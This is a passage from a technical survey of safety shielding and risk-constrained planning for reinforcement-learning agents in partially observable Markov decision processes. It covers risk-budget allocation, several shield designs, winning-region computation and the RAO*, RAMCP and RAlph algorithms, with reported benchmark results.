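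The theorem is about fully observed models, but it also holds for POMDPs because an MDP is a POMDP in which each observation reveals the state. A shield that worked for every POMDP would therefore have to work for this example too. The same dilemma arises for a shield at the doors after two conflicting reports.

### Dividing the risk among the branches

A designer can get around the problem by giving each branch its own share of the risk in advance. Let δ(h) be the limit at history h, for an agent that has survived so far. An action a is then allowed at h only together with limits for the histories that may follow, and these must satisfy

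Pr(disaster | h, a) + Σₒ Pr(o and no disaster | h, a) × δ(h, a, o) ≤ δ(h)

The immediate risk plus the probability-weighted average of the surviving branches' limits must not exceed the parent's limit.

The rule guarantees the run-level limit because the expected limit, counting a disaster as a limit of 1, starts at δ and never rises from one step to the next. Every limit is at least zero, so the probability of disaster is at most the expected limit, and therefore at most δ.

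At the doors, the rule permits one of the two exceptions but not both. The agent can set a limit of 0.030 for runs in which the first two reports agree, and 0.15 for runs in which they conflict and the third report is "hazard on the left". This leaves a limit of about 0.066 for runs in which they conflict and the third report is "hazard on the right", so the agent must keep listening in those runs.

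Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, apply this idea to MDPs whose dangerous transitions are known. They add the current limit to the state, and the agent chooses limits for the next states as part of its action. They prove that every memoryless policy in this enlarged model meets the run-level limit, and that the best policy in that model earns nearly as much reward as the best safe policy in the original model.

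The agent keeps access to essentially all the good safe policies without contradicting the impossibility theorem, because here it has to tell the shield more. In the two-branch example, an agent whose policy is fatal only on the left must claim a limit of 1 for the left and 0 for the right before it knows which way the run will go. This gives the shield enough information about the other branch to judge the current one.

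Each branch's risk limit must be at least the lowest risk achievable from that branch, because otherwise no policy could meet it. The shield therefore requires a value for that lowest risk, either exact or slightly too high. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues point out that value iteration, the usual way of computing it, approaches the answer from below, so stopping early would make some states look safer than they are. They use variants that give an upper bound.

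When the agent also has to reach a target, a limit must allow it to get there as well as avoid disaster. At the doors, an agent with any positive limit can eventually open one if it waits for a large enough lead, but an agent with a limit of zero listens forever. A division that gives some branch a limit of zero can therefore violate condition 5 even though it is safe.

*ProSh* (2025) extends the approach to learners without a known model. Its risk budgets only have to balance approximately from one step to the next, and some policy must be able to stay approximately within each one.

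### Shielding an agent that makes no claims

Many agents come with a finished policy that proposes actions but doesn't allocate risk, so a shield for such an agent has to work with the actions alone. One practical design, the δ-shield, compares each proposed action with the safest one available and blocks it if it is riskier by more than a factor set by δ, which here is a tuning parameter, not the risk limit. The δ-shield doesn't account for risks the agent has already taken.

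Heck and colleagues show why that is a problem with a model in which the agent meets two optional risks of 0.1 each and then an unavoidable risk of 0.1. If the limit is 0.2, the agent can take one optional risk, which brings the total to 0.19, but not both, which would bring it to 0.271. The δ-shield treats the two optional risks the same way, so it either allows both and breaks the limit or blocks both and is too strict. A shield that is safe without being too strict has to take into account what the agent did before.

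They propose two shields that keep a running total. The optimistic shield adds up how much the agent's choices have raised the lowest achievable risk, weighting each increase by the probability of getting to that point:

incurred risk = Σₖ Pr(hₖ) × (lowest risk after choice k − lowest risk before it)

The optimistic shield allows a choice as long as this total is no more than the limit minus the lowest risk at the start. It works as if the agent would take the safest actions everywhere else in the tree. In the two-branch example, the fatal action on the left has an incurred risk of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so the shield allows it. It allows the fatal action on the right for the same reason, and the agent may then die in every run. The shield never interferes with a safe policy, but it guarantees only that the choices it allows on any one path are consistent with some safe policy.

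The pessimistic shield works as if the agent would take the most dangerous actions everywhere else. It adds up how much the agent's choices have lowered the highest possible risk, and allows actions other than the safest ones only when that reduction is large enough to guarantee the limit. In the example, the highest risk is 1, so the agent's choices must have lowered it by at least 0.5. Proposing the fatal action on the left doesn't lower it at all, so the shield blocks that action, and the same happens on the right. This shield makes every policy safe, but it can be very strict.

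Saturated shields, as Heck and colleagues call them, lie between the two. A saturated shield is safe but would become unsafe if it allowed any additional policy. There are usually many. In the example, each number p between 0 and 1 gives a saturated shield that allows the fatal action with probability up to p on the left and up to 1 − p on the right. Choosing a saturated shield therefore fixes how the risk is divided for all policies, instead of leaving the division to the agent. At least one saturated shield always exists, but the general proof relies on the axiom of choice and doesn't show how to construct one.

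### Building a shield from experience

Designers generally can't compute a saturated shield directly, so Heck and colleagues work toward one in steps. Their offline construction starts with the classical shield and a log of choices that the agent has made or proposed, each with its history. For each choice in the log, it tentatively allows that choice and the earlier choices that led to it, then calculates the highest risk of any policy the shield would now allow. If this risk exceeds the limit, the construction rejects the new choice. Otherwise, it keeps the choice.

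Every shield along the way is safe and makes the same decisions on the choices in the log as some saturated shield. But the result depends on the order of the log. If the fatal action on the left comes first, the shield accepts it and must reject the one on the right. Accepting a useless risk early in the log can therefore force the shield to reject a useful one later.

The online construction needs no log. It starts with the classical shield, records what the agent proposes during each run, and extends the shield between runs, so the agent can't take a newly accepted risk until the next run. This delay is essential because deciding in advance what to allow is safe only if the decision doesn't depend on which branch the agent has turned out to be in. If the shield could change during a run, it would add the fatal action on the left in runs that went left and the one on the right in runs that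 went right. Each updated shield would be safe, but the agent would die in every run.

Heck and colleagues compared the shields on four models: a small corridor with a pit, a power-management problem, and two drone-delivery tasks with 1,859 and about 87,000 states. For each model, they ran an agent that ignored safety, one trained to be cautious, and one that acted at random. All the models had a policy with zero risk. The table gives results from the smaller drone task for the agent that ignored safety, whose risk there without a shield was 0.240. "Allowed" is the share of the agent's choices that the shield left unchanged.

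| Shield | Risk, limit 0.05 | Allowed | Risk, limit 0.2 | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | 0.000 | 20.7% | 0.000 | 20.7% |
| δ-shield (additive version) | 0.001 | 21.1% | 0.240 | 100% |
| Optimistic | 0.234 | 81.3% | 0.242 | 100% |
| Pessimistic | 0.000 | 20.7% | 0.000 | 20.7% |
| Online | 0.049 | 25.4% | 0.160 | 53.8% |
| Offline | 0.050 | 25.9% | 0.200 | 65.6% |
| Offline, memoryless | 0.000 | 20.8% | 0.054 | 23.9% |

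The optimistic shield failed badly at the lower limit, and the pessimistic one was no better than the classical shield. The offline shield used the full risk limit of 0.2 and allowed about three times as many choices as the classical shield. At the limit of 0.05, the extra risk raised the share of allowed choices by only about five percentage points. These figures measure how much freedom the drone had, not how often it delivered anything.

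The constructed shields gained least with the random agent. In the same drone task, the offline shield allowed 72.2% of the random agent's choices at every limit, the same share as the classical shield. This is probably because a random agent rarely repeats a long history, so a decision about one history seldom applies again. A memoryless shield, which decides from the current state alone, generalizes better. It allowed 81.2% of the random agent's choices at a limit of 0.2, with a risk of 0.027. But for the agent that ignored safety, it lost most of the offline shield's gain in allowed choices, as the table shows.

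Each offline shield was built from a million steps of experience, but 40,000 steps were usually enough to come close to the final share of allowed choices. The online shield was the slowest, at about 700 decisions per second in the smaller drone task, compared with 2,700 for the classical shield.

These shields need the full model and an agent that observes its state. In principle, a designer could apply them to a POMDP with a fixed number of steps by treating each history as a state. But the number of histories grows exponentially with the number of steps, and the shield needs the lowest achievable risk at each history. For the four models, computing those risks took less than a second.

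## Computing the safe set when no risk is accepted

If an agent must never enter the avoid set and must reach the target with probability one, a designer can in principle compute the largest safe set exactly. This set, called the maximal winning region, contains every belief support from which some policy meets both requirements.

### Why the probabilities drop out

Under a fixed policy, the probability of disaster from a belief b is a weighted average over the hidden states, Σₛ b(s) × Pr(disaster | s). No term is negative, so the average is zero only if the probability of disaster is zero from every state with positive weight. Likewise, the probability of reaching the target is one only if it is one from every such state. A policy that is certain to avoid disaster and reach the target from one belief is therefore certain to do so from every belief with the same support, meaning the same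 set of states with positive weight.

The exact transition probabilities don't matter either. If a system moves at random among finitely many states, and every state has some path to the target, it will reach the target with probability one. If each attempt has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, the agent just needs more attempts on average.

Reaching the target with probability one is a slightly weaker requirement than reaching it in every possible run. Suppose the agent at the two doors also has a window that is usually misted over. Each look shows the hazard's position with probability 0.1 and otherwise shows nothing. The agent could look forever and see only mist, but the probability of n such looks in a row is 0.9ⁿ, which shrinks to zero. If the agent looks until the mist clears and then opens the safe door, it reaches the target with probability one, after ten looks on average.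 *A Symbolic SAT-based Algorithm for Almost-sure Reachability with Small Strategies in POMDPs* (Chatterjee, Chmelík and Davies, 2015) contrasts this with contingent planning, which treats chance as an adversary. An adversary could keep the window misted forever, so a contingent planner would reject the policy.

### Deleting the losing supports

The belief-support model is a fully observed MDP whose states are the supports. An action leads from one support to another if some possible observation produces that change, and the model gives each such transition an arbitrary positive probability. A support is unsafe if it contains any avoid state, and is a target only if all its states are target states.

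A designer can find the maximal winning region in this model by deletion:

1. Start with every support that contains no avoid state.
2. At each remaining support, allow only those actions after which every possible next support also remains.
3. Delete every support that contains a state from which no sequence of allowed actions can lead to the target.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

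The procedure never deletes a winning support, because a winning policy can't risk moving to a support from which no policy wins. Every remaining support is winning, because choosing uniformly at random among the allowed actions reaches the target with probability one, as Chatterjee, Chmelík and colleagues (2014) prove in *Optimal Cost Almost-sure Reachability in POMDPs*.

Step 3 has to check each state in a support separately. Suppose a detector replaces the window, and it beeps one time in ten if the hazard is on the left and never beeps if the hazard is on the right. After a beep, the agent knows it can safely open the right-hand door, so the support "left or right" has a path to the target. But if the hazard is on the right, the agent will wait forever for a beep. The algorithm must therefore remove this support, because the state with the hazard on the right has no path to the target.

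The repetition matters because one deletion can cause others. Suppose each look through the window has a 0.01 probability of jamming the shutter permanently closed, and the agent can see when this happens. If the shutter jams before the agent has seen the hazard, the agent can never safely open a door, so the first pass deletes the support that results. The second pass disallows looking, since it might lead to the deleted support. Without looking, the agent cannot learn where the hazard is, so the procedure deletes the starting support as well.

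### How hard the problem is

If n states look alike, they can form 2ⁿ − 1 different supports, so the model can be exponentially larger than the POMDP. In *Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes*, Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger (2009) prove that deciding whether a winning policy exists is EXPTIME-complete, so the problem can be solved in exponential time, but no polynomial-time algorithm can solve every instance. When the agent sees the state, the problem can be solved in polynomial time.

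Zero risk is still the easier case. With no limit on the length of a run, no algorithm can decide in general whether some policy reaches the target with at least a given probability below one. *Revealing POMDPs* (2025) describes a similar contrast for parity objectives, a broader class of goals. For policies with finite memory, deciding whether one can meet the objective with probability one is EXPTIME-complete, while deciding whether one can meet it with at least a given probability is undecidable in general.

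A winning policy may also need exponential memory. The proofs use hidden loops whose lengths are prime numbers. In the version by Chatterjee, Chmelík and colleagues, the agent leaves a recognisable starting state and lands at the beginning of one of several loops, without knowing which. All loop positions look the same. At each step the agent can wait or jump. Waiting moves it one position forward with probability one half and otherwise returns it to the starting state. Jumping from the last position of a loop reaches the target with probability one half and otherwise returns the agent to the starting state, but jumping from any other position is fatal.

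With loops of 2, 3 and 5 positions, the agent can't safely jump until it has been in a loop for 30 consecutive steps, when it is first certain to be at the last position, whichever loop it is in. So it has to count to 30 in a model with only 13 states. With the first eight primes, the loops have 77 positions in total and the agent has to count to 9,699,690.

### Searching for simple policies

Many practical problems have much simpler solutions, so Chatterjee, Chmelík and Davies search for memoryless policies, which choose an action from the latest observation alone. Deciding whether such a winning policy exists is NP-complete, so they translate the question into a logical formula and give it to a SAT solver, which looks for true-or-false values that satisfy the formula.

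Junges and colleagues start from a slightly modified version of this formula. Each state produces one fixed observation, and a designer can model a noisy sensor by making its last reading part of the state. The formula has three kinds of variables:

- A(z, a) is true if the policy may take action a after observation z.
- C(s) is true if the policy may reach state s.
- P(s, j) is true if the policy has a path from state s to the target of at most j steps.

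The first constraints make C(s) true for every possible starting state and false for every avoid state, and require at least one action for each observation. The closure constraint is

C(s) and A(obs(s), a) → C(s′), for every s′ that action a may lead to from s

This covers every possible outcome of every action the policy may take, so a policy that satisfies it never enters the avoid set. The ranking constraints deal with the target:

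C(s) → P(s, k)

P(s, j) ↔ some action the policy may take in s can lead to a state s′ with P(s′, j − 1)

P(s, 0) holds only for target states, so each reachable state needs a possible path of at most k steps to the target. Because every reachable state has such a path, the target is eventually reached with probability 1. If k equals the number of states and the solver finds no solution, no memoryless winning policy exists.

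This "one-shot" method requires the user to choose k in advance, and the formula grows with k. To allow some memory, the user must also guess how much is needed and enlarge the POMDP to match. The method produces a single policy from a single starting support, which gives a learner little room to explore.

Junges and colleagues replace P(s, j) with a real number R(s) and require every reachable state to have some possible successor with a lower number. This allows paths of any length without enlarging the formula. They also let the solver start from any support not yet in the region, instead of a fixed one. When the solver finds a policy that wins from such a support, the algorithm adds the support to the region and searches again.

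### Shortcuts in the cheese maze

The other change is to reuse policies that the solver has already found. Junges and colleagues illustrate this with a maze of eleven cells:

```
1   2   3   4   5
6       7       8
9      10      11
```

The agent moves between adjacent cells and observes only the directions in which it can go. Cells 6, 7 and 8 look the same because each is open to the north and south. The agent must reach cell 10 and avoid cells 9 and 11.

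A memoryless policy can win from the support {1, 5}. The agent moves inward from cells 1 and 5. In cells 2 and 4, which also look alike, it goes east or west at random. It goes south in cells 3 and 7 and never enters cell 6 or 8.

No memoryless policy can win from {6, 8}. Going south would be fatal, so the agent has to go north. But a memoryless policy that goes north in cells 6 and 8 also goes north in cell 7, so it never reaches cell 10, which the agent can enter only by going south from cell 7.

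The algorithm now adds a "shortcut" action, which stands for following the first policy from then on. In the model, the shortcut leads directly to the target from any state where that policy wins and to the avoid set from any other state. The solver can then find a memoryless policy for {6, 8} that goes north and then takes the shortcut in cell 1 or 5. In the actual maze, the agent goes north the first time it sees a north–south passage and south when it later reaches cell 7. This takes a small amount of memory, which the user didn't have to specify.

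The same policy wins from {6, 7, 8} if the agent can also take the shortcut in cell 3. The resulting shield allows only north at {6, 8} and {6, 7, 8}, but both directions at {7}, where the agent knows its position.

The final version encodes the shortcuts in the formula, so the algorithm doesn't have to rebuild the POMDP. Extra variables record which earlier policy the agent follows after each observation and whether it takes one ordinary action first.

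### Sound but incomplete

Every support the algorithm adds comes with a winning policy, so a user can stop at any time and still have a valid shield. The deletion procedure starts with too many supports, so stopping it early may leave losing ones in the result.

Building the region upward can make the algorithm stop too soon, because it ends once no sufficiently simple policy, with the help of shortcuts, can add another support. It would fail on the prime-length loops. Every attempt to reach the target from inside a loop may send the agent back to the start, so a position in a loop is winning only if the start is, and the start is winning only if the agent can already count to 30. The algorithm has no smaller piece to begin with, so it would find nothing beyond the target. Giving the policies enough memory makes the method complete but also makes the computation exponential again.

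Junges and colleagues compared their method with a model checker that works on the full belief-support model. The model checker stores this model in decision diagrams, which save space by representing repeated structure only once. Each run used one core of a laptop, with limits of 15 minutes and 6 GB of memory. The table shows six of the twelve test problems.

| Task | States | Supports | Winning supports found | Iterative method | Decision diagrams |
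|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocks, 4 × 4 grid | 331 | 3.5 × 10⁵ | 3.5 × 10⁵ | 19 s | 400 s |
| Rocks, 6 × 6 | 816 | 7.7 × 10²⁵ | 7.7 × 10²⁵ | 753 s | timed out |
| Refuel, 6 × 6 | 270 | 5.6 × 10¹⁴ | 1.2 × 10¹¹ | 6 s | 219 s |
| Avoid, 7 × 7 | 13,021 | 2.9 × 10¹⁷ | 2.9 × 10¹⁷ | 745 s | timed out |
| Obstacle, 6 × 6 | 37 | 1.1 × 10⁹ | 4.1 × 10⁷ | 2 s | 6 s |
| Obstacle, 8 × 8 | 65 | 2.9 × 10¹⁷ | 3.8 × 10¹⁴ | 30 s | out of memory |

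In Rocks, a robot must test two rocks and bring back a valuable one without picking up a dangerous one. In Refuel, a rover has limited energy and noisy sensors. In Avoid, a robot must keep its distance from patrols. In Obstacle, the agent doesn't know exactly where it starts or how far each move takes it, and it observes only whether it has reached a trap or the exit. The number of states is a poor guide to difficulty here. The larger Obstacle task has only 65 states, but nearly all of them give the agent the same observation.

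The iterative method finished all twelve problems, while the decision-diagram method finished only three. Although the iterative method isn't guaranteed to find the maximal region, Junges and colleagues report that it did so on their test problems. This is harder to confirm for the larger problems because the decision-diagram method, which is designed to guarantee the maximal region, usually didn't finish.

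They also compared it with the one-shot method on the easier job of finding one policy from the start. With two memory states and paths of up to 30 steps, the one-shot method solved four of the twelve problems. When they chose the best settings for each problem by hand, it solved eleven and was sometimes faster than the iterative method. But on the larger Obstacle task, it took 195 seconds even with those settings, while the iterative method took less than one second.

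### From staying safe to reaching the target

A shielded agent in the cheese maze could walk back and forth between cells 2 and 3 forever without taking a blocked action. Junges and colleagues rule this out with a fairness condition, which requires the agent to keep trying every allowed action.

For every combination of a hidden state and a support in the region, some sequence of allowed actions can lead to the target. There are finitely many combinations, so an agent that gives each allowed action at least some fixed positive probability has at least a fixed positive chance of reaching the target within a fixed number of steps, wherever it starts in the region. If it fails, it is still in the region and has at least the same chance again, so the probability that it never reaches the target is zero.

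Turning off random exploration after training may break this guarantee, because an agent that always picks the action it rates highest can get stuck in a cycle. The guarantee against disaster still holds, since it does not depend on fairness.

The guarantee also doesn't limit how long the agent takes. In the example with loops of 2, 3 and 5 positions, an attempt succeeds with probability 2⁻³⁰ and lasts about three steps on average, so even the best policy needs about 3.2 billion steps to reach the target. Chatterjee, Chmelík and colleagues prove that the expected time can grow doubly exponentially with the size of the POMDP. If the agent has to meet a deadline, the designer must include the deadline in the model, for example by adding a clock to the state and putting late arrivals in the avoid set.

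### Splitting the problem into parts

Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025), in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, reduce the computation by building several small shields instead of one large one. For the 8 × 8 Obstacle task, they divide the grid into four quadrants and build a submodel for each. A submodel contains the quadrant's states and every state the agent can enter directly from them. The agent can't leave these border states within the submodel, because the neighbouring shield covers what happens next.

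Each submodel keeps the avoid states it contains. If it doesn't contain the target, its local target is the border with a neighbouring submodel from which the agent can continue toward the actual target. The designer also has to assume a large enough set of states in which the agent may enter each quadrant. A computer can then compute the local shields in parallel.

While the agent is running, each shield receives the part of the current support that lies in its submodel. The agent may take an action only if all the shields allow it. If the support includes one cell in the top-left quadrant and another in the top-right, the action must be acceptable from both.

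Carr and colleagues prove that no sequence of actions allowed in this way can enter the avoid set. Their theorem covers less than the one for a single shield. It doesn't show that the agent will reach the target, and it doesn't rule out conflicts between shields. If the agent can't tell which of two quadrants it is in, one shield might allow only a move left and the other only a move right, which leaves the agent with no allowed action.

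Splitting made no difference or even cost time on the smallest problems, but helped on larger ones. With a limit of 100,000 seconds, about 28 hours, the results included:

| Task | States in the full model | One shield | Several shields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle, 6 × 6 | 37 | 1 s | 2 s |
| Obstacle, 10 × 10 | 101 | 598 s | 55 s |
| Obstacle, 20 × 20 | 401 | timed out | 1,605 s |
| Refuel, 16 × 16 | 4,609 | timed out | 860 s |
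| Intercept, 10 × 10 | 9,690 | 1,861 s | 450 s |
| Intercept, 16 × 16 | 49,235 | timed out | 4,601 s |

Carr and colleagues describe this as an improvement of two orders of magnitude in problem size, but the state counts they list show a smaller increase. In Intercept, where the agent has to catch a robot before it escapes, the largest model solved with several shields has about five times as many states as the largest solved with one. The increase in the number of supports could be far greater.

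In the learning experiments, agents without a shield violated the safety requirement 3,153 times on average during training and 1,023 times afterwards, while agents with either kind of shield never violated it. During training, 90% of runs with a single shield succeeded, compared with 75% with several shields and 25% with none. After training, 95% of runs with either kind of shield succeeded, compared with 40% without one. The lower success rate with several shields during training is consistent with their weaker guarantee, since they did less to guide the agent to the target.

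Carr and colleagues chose all the divisions by hand. They suggest that an algorithm could look for parts of the transition graph with few connections between them, but they haven't tested this. Dividing a problem would probably help little if every part affects every other.

### When a remote possibility forbids everything

The main objection to accepting no risk is that one remote possibility can rule out every useful action. With the shutter that jams in 1% of looks, the agent would reach the target in 10 out of 11 runs and never be in danger, but the starting support is still not in the winning region. If the shutter jammed once in a million looks, the agent would succeed in about 99.999% of runs, and the starting support would still be outside the winning region. If opening the safe door had a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster, the agent could never open it.

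This is a practical problem for agents with learned sensors. In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal (2026) study systems such as a taxiing aircraft that uses a camera and a neural network to follow the centre line of a runway. If the network can mistake any position for any other, no observation rules a position out, as with the reports at the doors. They find that shields based on supports are sound but can be too conservative to use. They instead estimate how often the network makes each mistake and require actions to be safe with a stated probability.

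Probability estimates can be wrong, but the winning region doesn't depend on them. It stays the same if a sensor becomes less accurate or a motor slips more often, as long as the same events remain possible. Chatterjee, Chmelík and Davies add that choosing an acceptable probability below one can be difficult when the model is simplified or imprecise.

The reply is convincing when the designer knows for certain what can and can't happen, as with walls, locks or the rules of a computer protocol. The graph still has to be right, because leaving out a transition that does occur can expose the agent to disaster. Including one that never occurs doesn't create this danger, but it can make the shield too strict or leave the agent without a real path to the target.

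When sensors are noisy and machinery is worn, almost any event has some tiny probability, so a designer who wants a usable region has to leave some events out. If the omitted events have a combined probability of at most one in a million per step, the chance that any of them occurs in a run of 1,000 steps is at most 0.001. The designer has therefore accepted a small positive risk, and the agent is safe with a probability of at least 0.999.

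## Planning with a budget of risk

A planner allowed a small risk can choose from many more policies than one allowed none. But it needs the actual probabilities, not just the belief supports, and it has to decide where in the history tree to take the risk.

### What no algorithm can decide

If runs have no fixed length, no algorithm can decide for every POMDP whether some policy reaches the target with at least a given probability, such as 0.95. Madani, Hanks and Condon prove this in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*.

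The result follows from an older one about probabilistic finite automata. Such a machine reads a string of symbols and moves at random between its states after each symbol. No algorithm can decide for every machine whether some string makes it accept with more than a given probability. In a POMDP where every observation is the same, a plan is a list of actions, and the actions can correspond to the machine's symbols. An algorithm that could always tell whether a good enough plan exists could therefore also decide whether such a string exists for any machine.

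A computer can still try every plan of one action, then every plan of two, and so on. This search eventually finds a good enough plan if one exists. Otherwise the search never ends, and no general method can establish that longer plans won't do better.

Madani and colleagues extend the result to discounted rewards, but there a planner can get as close to the answer as it likes. Chatterjee, Elgyütt and colleagues (2018), in *Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives*, study a planner that must earn at least a threshold payoff τ with probability 1 − α or more, and maximize its expected payoff subject to that. They show that it is enough to plan for N steps if

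γᴺ × (largest reward − smallest reward) ≤ (1 − γ) × ε/2

where zero counts as one of the rewards and ε is the acceptable error. With γ = 0.95, rewards between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.1, this gives 117 steps. The resulting policy keeps its failure probability within α, but only against a payoff threshold lowered by ε.

This argument depends on discounting, which makes late rewards negligible. Late steps still matter under a limit on the probability of ever entering the avoid set, because a disaster at step 10,000 is as bad as one at step 10. Planners therefore usually fix the number of steps, and the limit covers only those steps. This makes the problem solvable in principle, since the tree is finite, but the tree can still be enormous. With three actions, two observations and five steps, a plan has 31 decision points, so there are 3³¹ ≈ 6 × 10¹⁴ deterministic plans.

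### Execution risk

The probability that a policy enters the avoid set at some point from now on is its execution risk. A run can fail at this step or at a later one, and it can fail later only if it survives this step. If the policy takes action a at history h, and p is the probability that this action leads into the avoid set, then

risk(h) = p + (1 − p) × Σₒ Pr(o | h, a, survival) × risk(h, a, o)

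The risk is zero once the agent has reached the target or run out of steps, so a planner can start at the ends of the tree and work backwards. The earlier rule for dividing a risk limit among branches is the same formula with limits in place of actual risks.

The later terms must use a belief updated on the agent's survival so far, because survival is evidence about the risk ahead. Suppose a footbridge is rotten with probability 0.1, a rotten bridge collapses with probability 0.5 at each crossing, and the agent has to cross twice. The first crossing has a risk of 0.05. If the bridge holds, the probability that it is rotten falls to 0.05/0.95 ≈ 0.053, so the second crossing has a risk of about 0.026. The execution risk is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.026 ≈ 0.075. A planner that did not update the belief would use a risk of 0.05 for both crossings and get 0.0975.

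### RAO*: discarding branches with a lower bound

Santana, Thiébaux and Williams (2016) systematically derived execution risk for POMDPs and based a search algorithm, RAO*, on it. RAO* starts from the initial belief and grows a graph of the beliefs that may follow. It repeatedly takes the plan that looks best so far, explores a belief this plan has not covered, and recalculates.

For beliefs it hasn't explored, RAO* uses an estimate of the reward still to come and a lower bound on the execution risk. If a partial plan exceeds the risk limit even when every unexplored belief is given its lower bound, no completion of the plan can meet the limit, so the algorithm can discard it.

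In the two-door example, suppose the run-level risk limit is 0.05 and a plan listens once, then opens the right-hand door after "hazard on the left". The plan does not yet specify an action after the other report, which occurs in half of the runs. Even if those runs carry no risk, the plan's risk is at least 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.075, which is above the limit, so the planner can drop the plan without evaluating any action after the other report.

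Zero is always a valid lower bound on risk. The lowest risk an agent could achieve if it saw the state is also a valid bound, and can be tighter, because more information never raises the lowest achievable risk. In the door example this bound is also zero, because an agent that saw the hazard would open the other door.

If RAO* runs to completion, it returns the best deterministic policy for a fixed number of steps. Santana and colleagues demonstrated it on restoring a power supply and on autonomous science agents. But *Vulcan* (2018), which proposes a tree search for fully observed models, points out that good estimates are hard to devise in an unfamiliar environment. In the worst case, RAO* must recompute its policy each time it adds a state and may go through every possible policy.

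Stopping the search early is dangerous because the lower bounds on risk make unexplored branches look safe. Chatterjee and colleagues give a small example with a risk limit of 2/3. When the search stops, the chosen plan has an estimated risk of 1/4, but the search hasn't reached a state that adds another 1/2. Any deterministic policy that makes the same choice therefore has a risk of 3/4.

### RAMCP: counting unexplored branches as failures

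Their own algorithm, RAMCP ("risk-aware POMCP"), makes the opposite assumption, that every branch is certain to fail until a simulation gets through it without failing. POMCP is Silver and Veness's tree search.

RAMCP defines failure as a payoff below τ. To apply it to a problem with a target and an avoid set, a designer can give a reward only at the target and set τ so that every run that arrives in time passes. An agent that listens until time runs out then also fails, so a single limit on failure covers both entering the avoid set and not reaching the target in time. The agent must be able to observe its rewards, because the algorithm has to determine from the history alone whether a run has passed.

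Before each real action, RAMCP goes through these steps:

1. **Simulate.** As in POMCP, it runs many simulations through an ordinary search tree, which records the average payoff that followed each action.
2. **Keep the successes.** If a simulated run meets the threshold, RAMCP copies its whole history into a second tree, the explicit tree. It calculates the exact belief at each of these histories and the exact probability of each observation.
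3. **Update the risk bounds.** Each history in the explicit tree has a number U, an upper bound on the lowest risk achievable from there. A successful end has U = 0, and a history outside the tree counts as 1. Working back from the new end, the planner sets

U(h, a) = 1 − Σₒ Pr(o | h, a) × (1 − U(h, a, o))

and lets U(h) be the smallest of these values over the actions.

4. **Choose.** When time is up, it solves a linear program over the explicit tree and draws an action from the resulting distribution.
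5. **Act and update.** It takes the action, receives an observation, adjusts the threshold and the risk limit, and keeps only the matching part of both trees.

In the door example, U starts at 1. Suppose that in the first successful simulation the agent hears "hazard on the left" twice and opens the right-hand door. This has probability 0.5 × 0.745 × 0.970 ≈ 0.361, so U at the root falls to 0.639. The mirror-image run lowers it to 0.278. Adding to the tree the successful runs in which the first two reports conflict and the agent follows the third lowers U to 0.061, which is still above a limit of 0.05. A fourth report doesn't help, since it can at most produce a tie, so the planner must find enough successful runs with five. If there is time for five reports and the planner finds all the successful runs, U falls to 0.027.

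The bound is always valid because the explicit tree contains a plan whose risk is at most U. In the limit, the explicit tree consists of exactly the histories that can still end in success, which Chatterjee and colleagues call the "safe sub-tree". Their definition is weaker than the one given earlier for a safe subtree, because the tree may contain very risky actions, such as opening a door without listening, which succeeds half the time.

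The linear program deals with those risks. First, RAMCP adds back every observation that is missing after an action in the explicit tree, so that the plan can't ignore bad news. Let x(h) be the probability that the plan produces history h, and x(h, a) the probability that it produces h and then takes action a. The program maximizes the expected payoff subject to

x(root) = 1

x(h) = Σₐ x(h, a)

x(h, a, o) = x(h, a) × Pr(o | h, a)

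Σ x(h) over the successful ends ≥ 1 − α

The first three constraints ensure that the numbers describe a possible plan, and the last imposes the risk limit. The branches that RAMCP has just added back count as failures in the last constraint, but the planner estimates their payoff from the ordinary search tree, so only its estimate of their risk is pessimistic.

If each listen slightly reduces the payoff and the agent has plenty of time, one solution to the door problem is the weighted coin described earlier, with which the agent opens a door after a single report in about 17% of runs. RAO* can't find this solution because it considers only deterministic policies. Excluding randomized policies can greatly reduce the expected payoff. In a maze with 67,584 states and a risk limit of 0.41, Chatterjee and colleagues obtained 1,167 with randomized choices and 645 without them. In a smaller maze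 with a limit of 0.3, the figures were 696 and 107.

After each observation, the new limit is the risk the plan had assigned to that branch. Suppose the agent tosses the coin at the doors and the result is to keep listening. The plan's risk from there is 0.030, so the limit falls from 0.05 to 0.030, and the agent can't toss the coin again the next time one side leads by a single report.

### What RAMCP promises when time is short

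If some policy meets the limit, RAMCP's failure probability converges to at most α as its search time grows without bound. With a suitable exploration setting, its expected payoff also converges to the best possible. Neither result gives the amount of search time needed.

For a finite search, Chatterjee and colleagues prove that the probability of failure in the rest of the run is at most the larger of u and α, where u is the value of U at the root after the first search. After only the first two successful simulations at the doors, this bound would be 0.278, though the designer asked for 0.05.

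When u is above the limit, the planner takes the action with the lowest risk bound and minimizes risk from then on. It can also detect that it has not met the limit, so a designer could program it not to start or to request more time. RAO* gives no such warning if it stops early.

The guarantee takes extra computation. In the experiments, the planner had five seconds for its first decision and 0.1 seconds for each later one. Average payoff generally fell as the risk limit became stricter, but not always, because the planner had too little time to explore the larger problems. Chatterjee and colleagues name the exact belief updates as the main obstacle. Approximate beliefs would be faster but would weaken the guarantee. The risk limits of 0.41 and 0.3 are also far higher than a designer would accept for a fatal hazard.

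### RAlph: replacing the bound with a prediction

Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning of Risk-Constrained Policies in Markov Decision Processes*, gave up the guarantee to gain speed. Their algorithm, RAlph, is for agents that observe the state. It also solves a linear program over a search tree, but at the leaves it uses predictions of payoff and risk learned from earlier runs. In their experiments, the predictor was a table with one entry for each state.

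They compared RAlph with their own version of RAMCP, adapted to the same fully observed tasks. Each entry covers 1,000 runs, with a time limit of one hour. RAlph's node counts include its training.

| Task | Risk limit | Risk, RAMCP | Risk, RAlph | Nodes searched, RAMCP | Nodes searched, RAlph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, 20 states | 0.1 | 0.082 | 0.094 | 16 million | 0.1 million |
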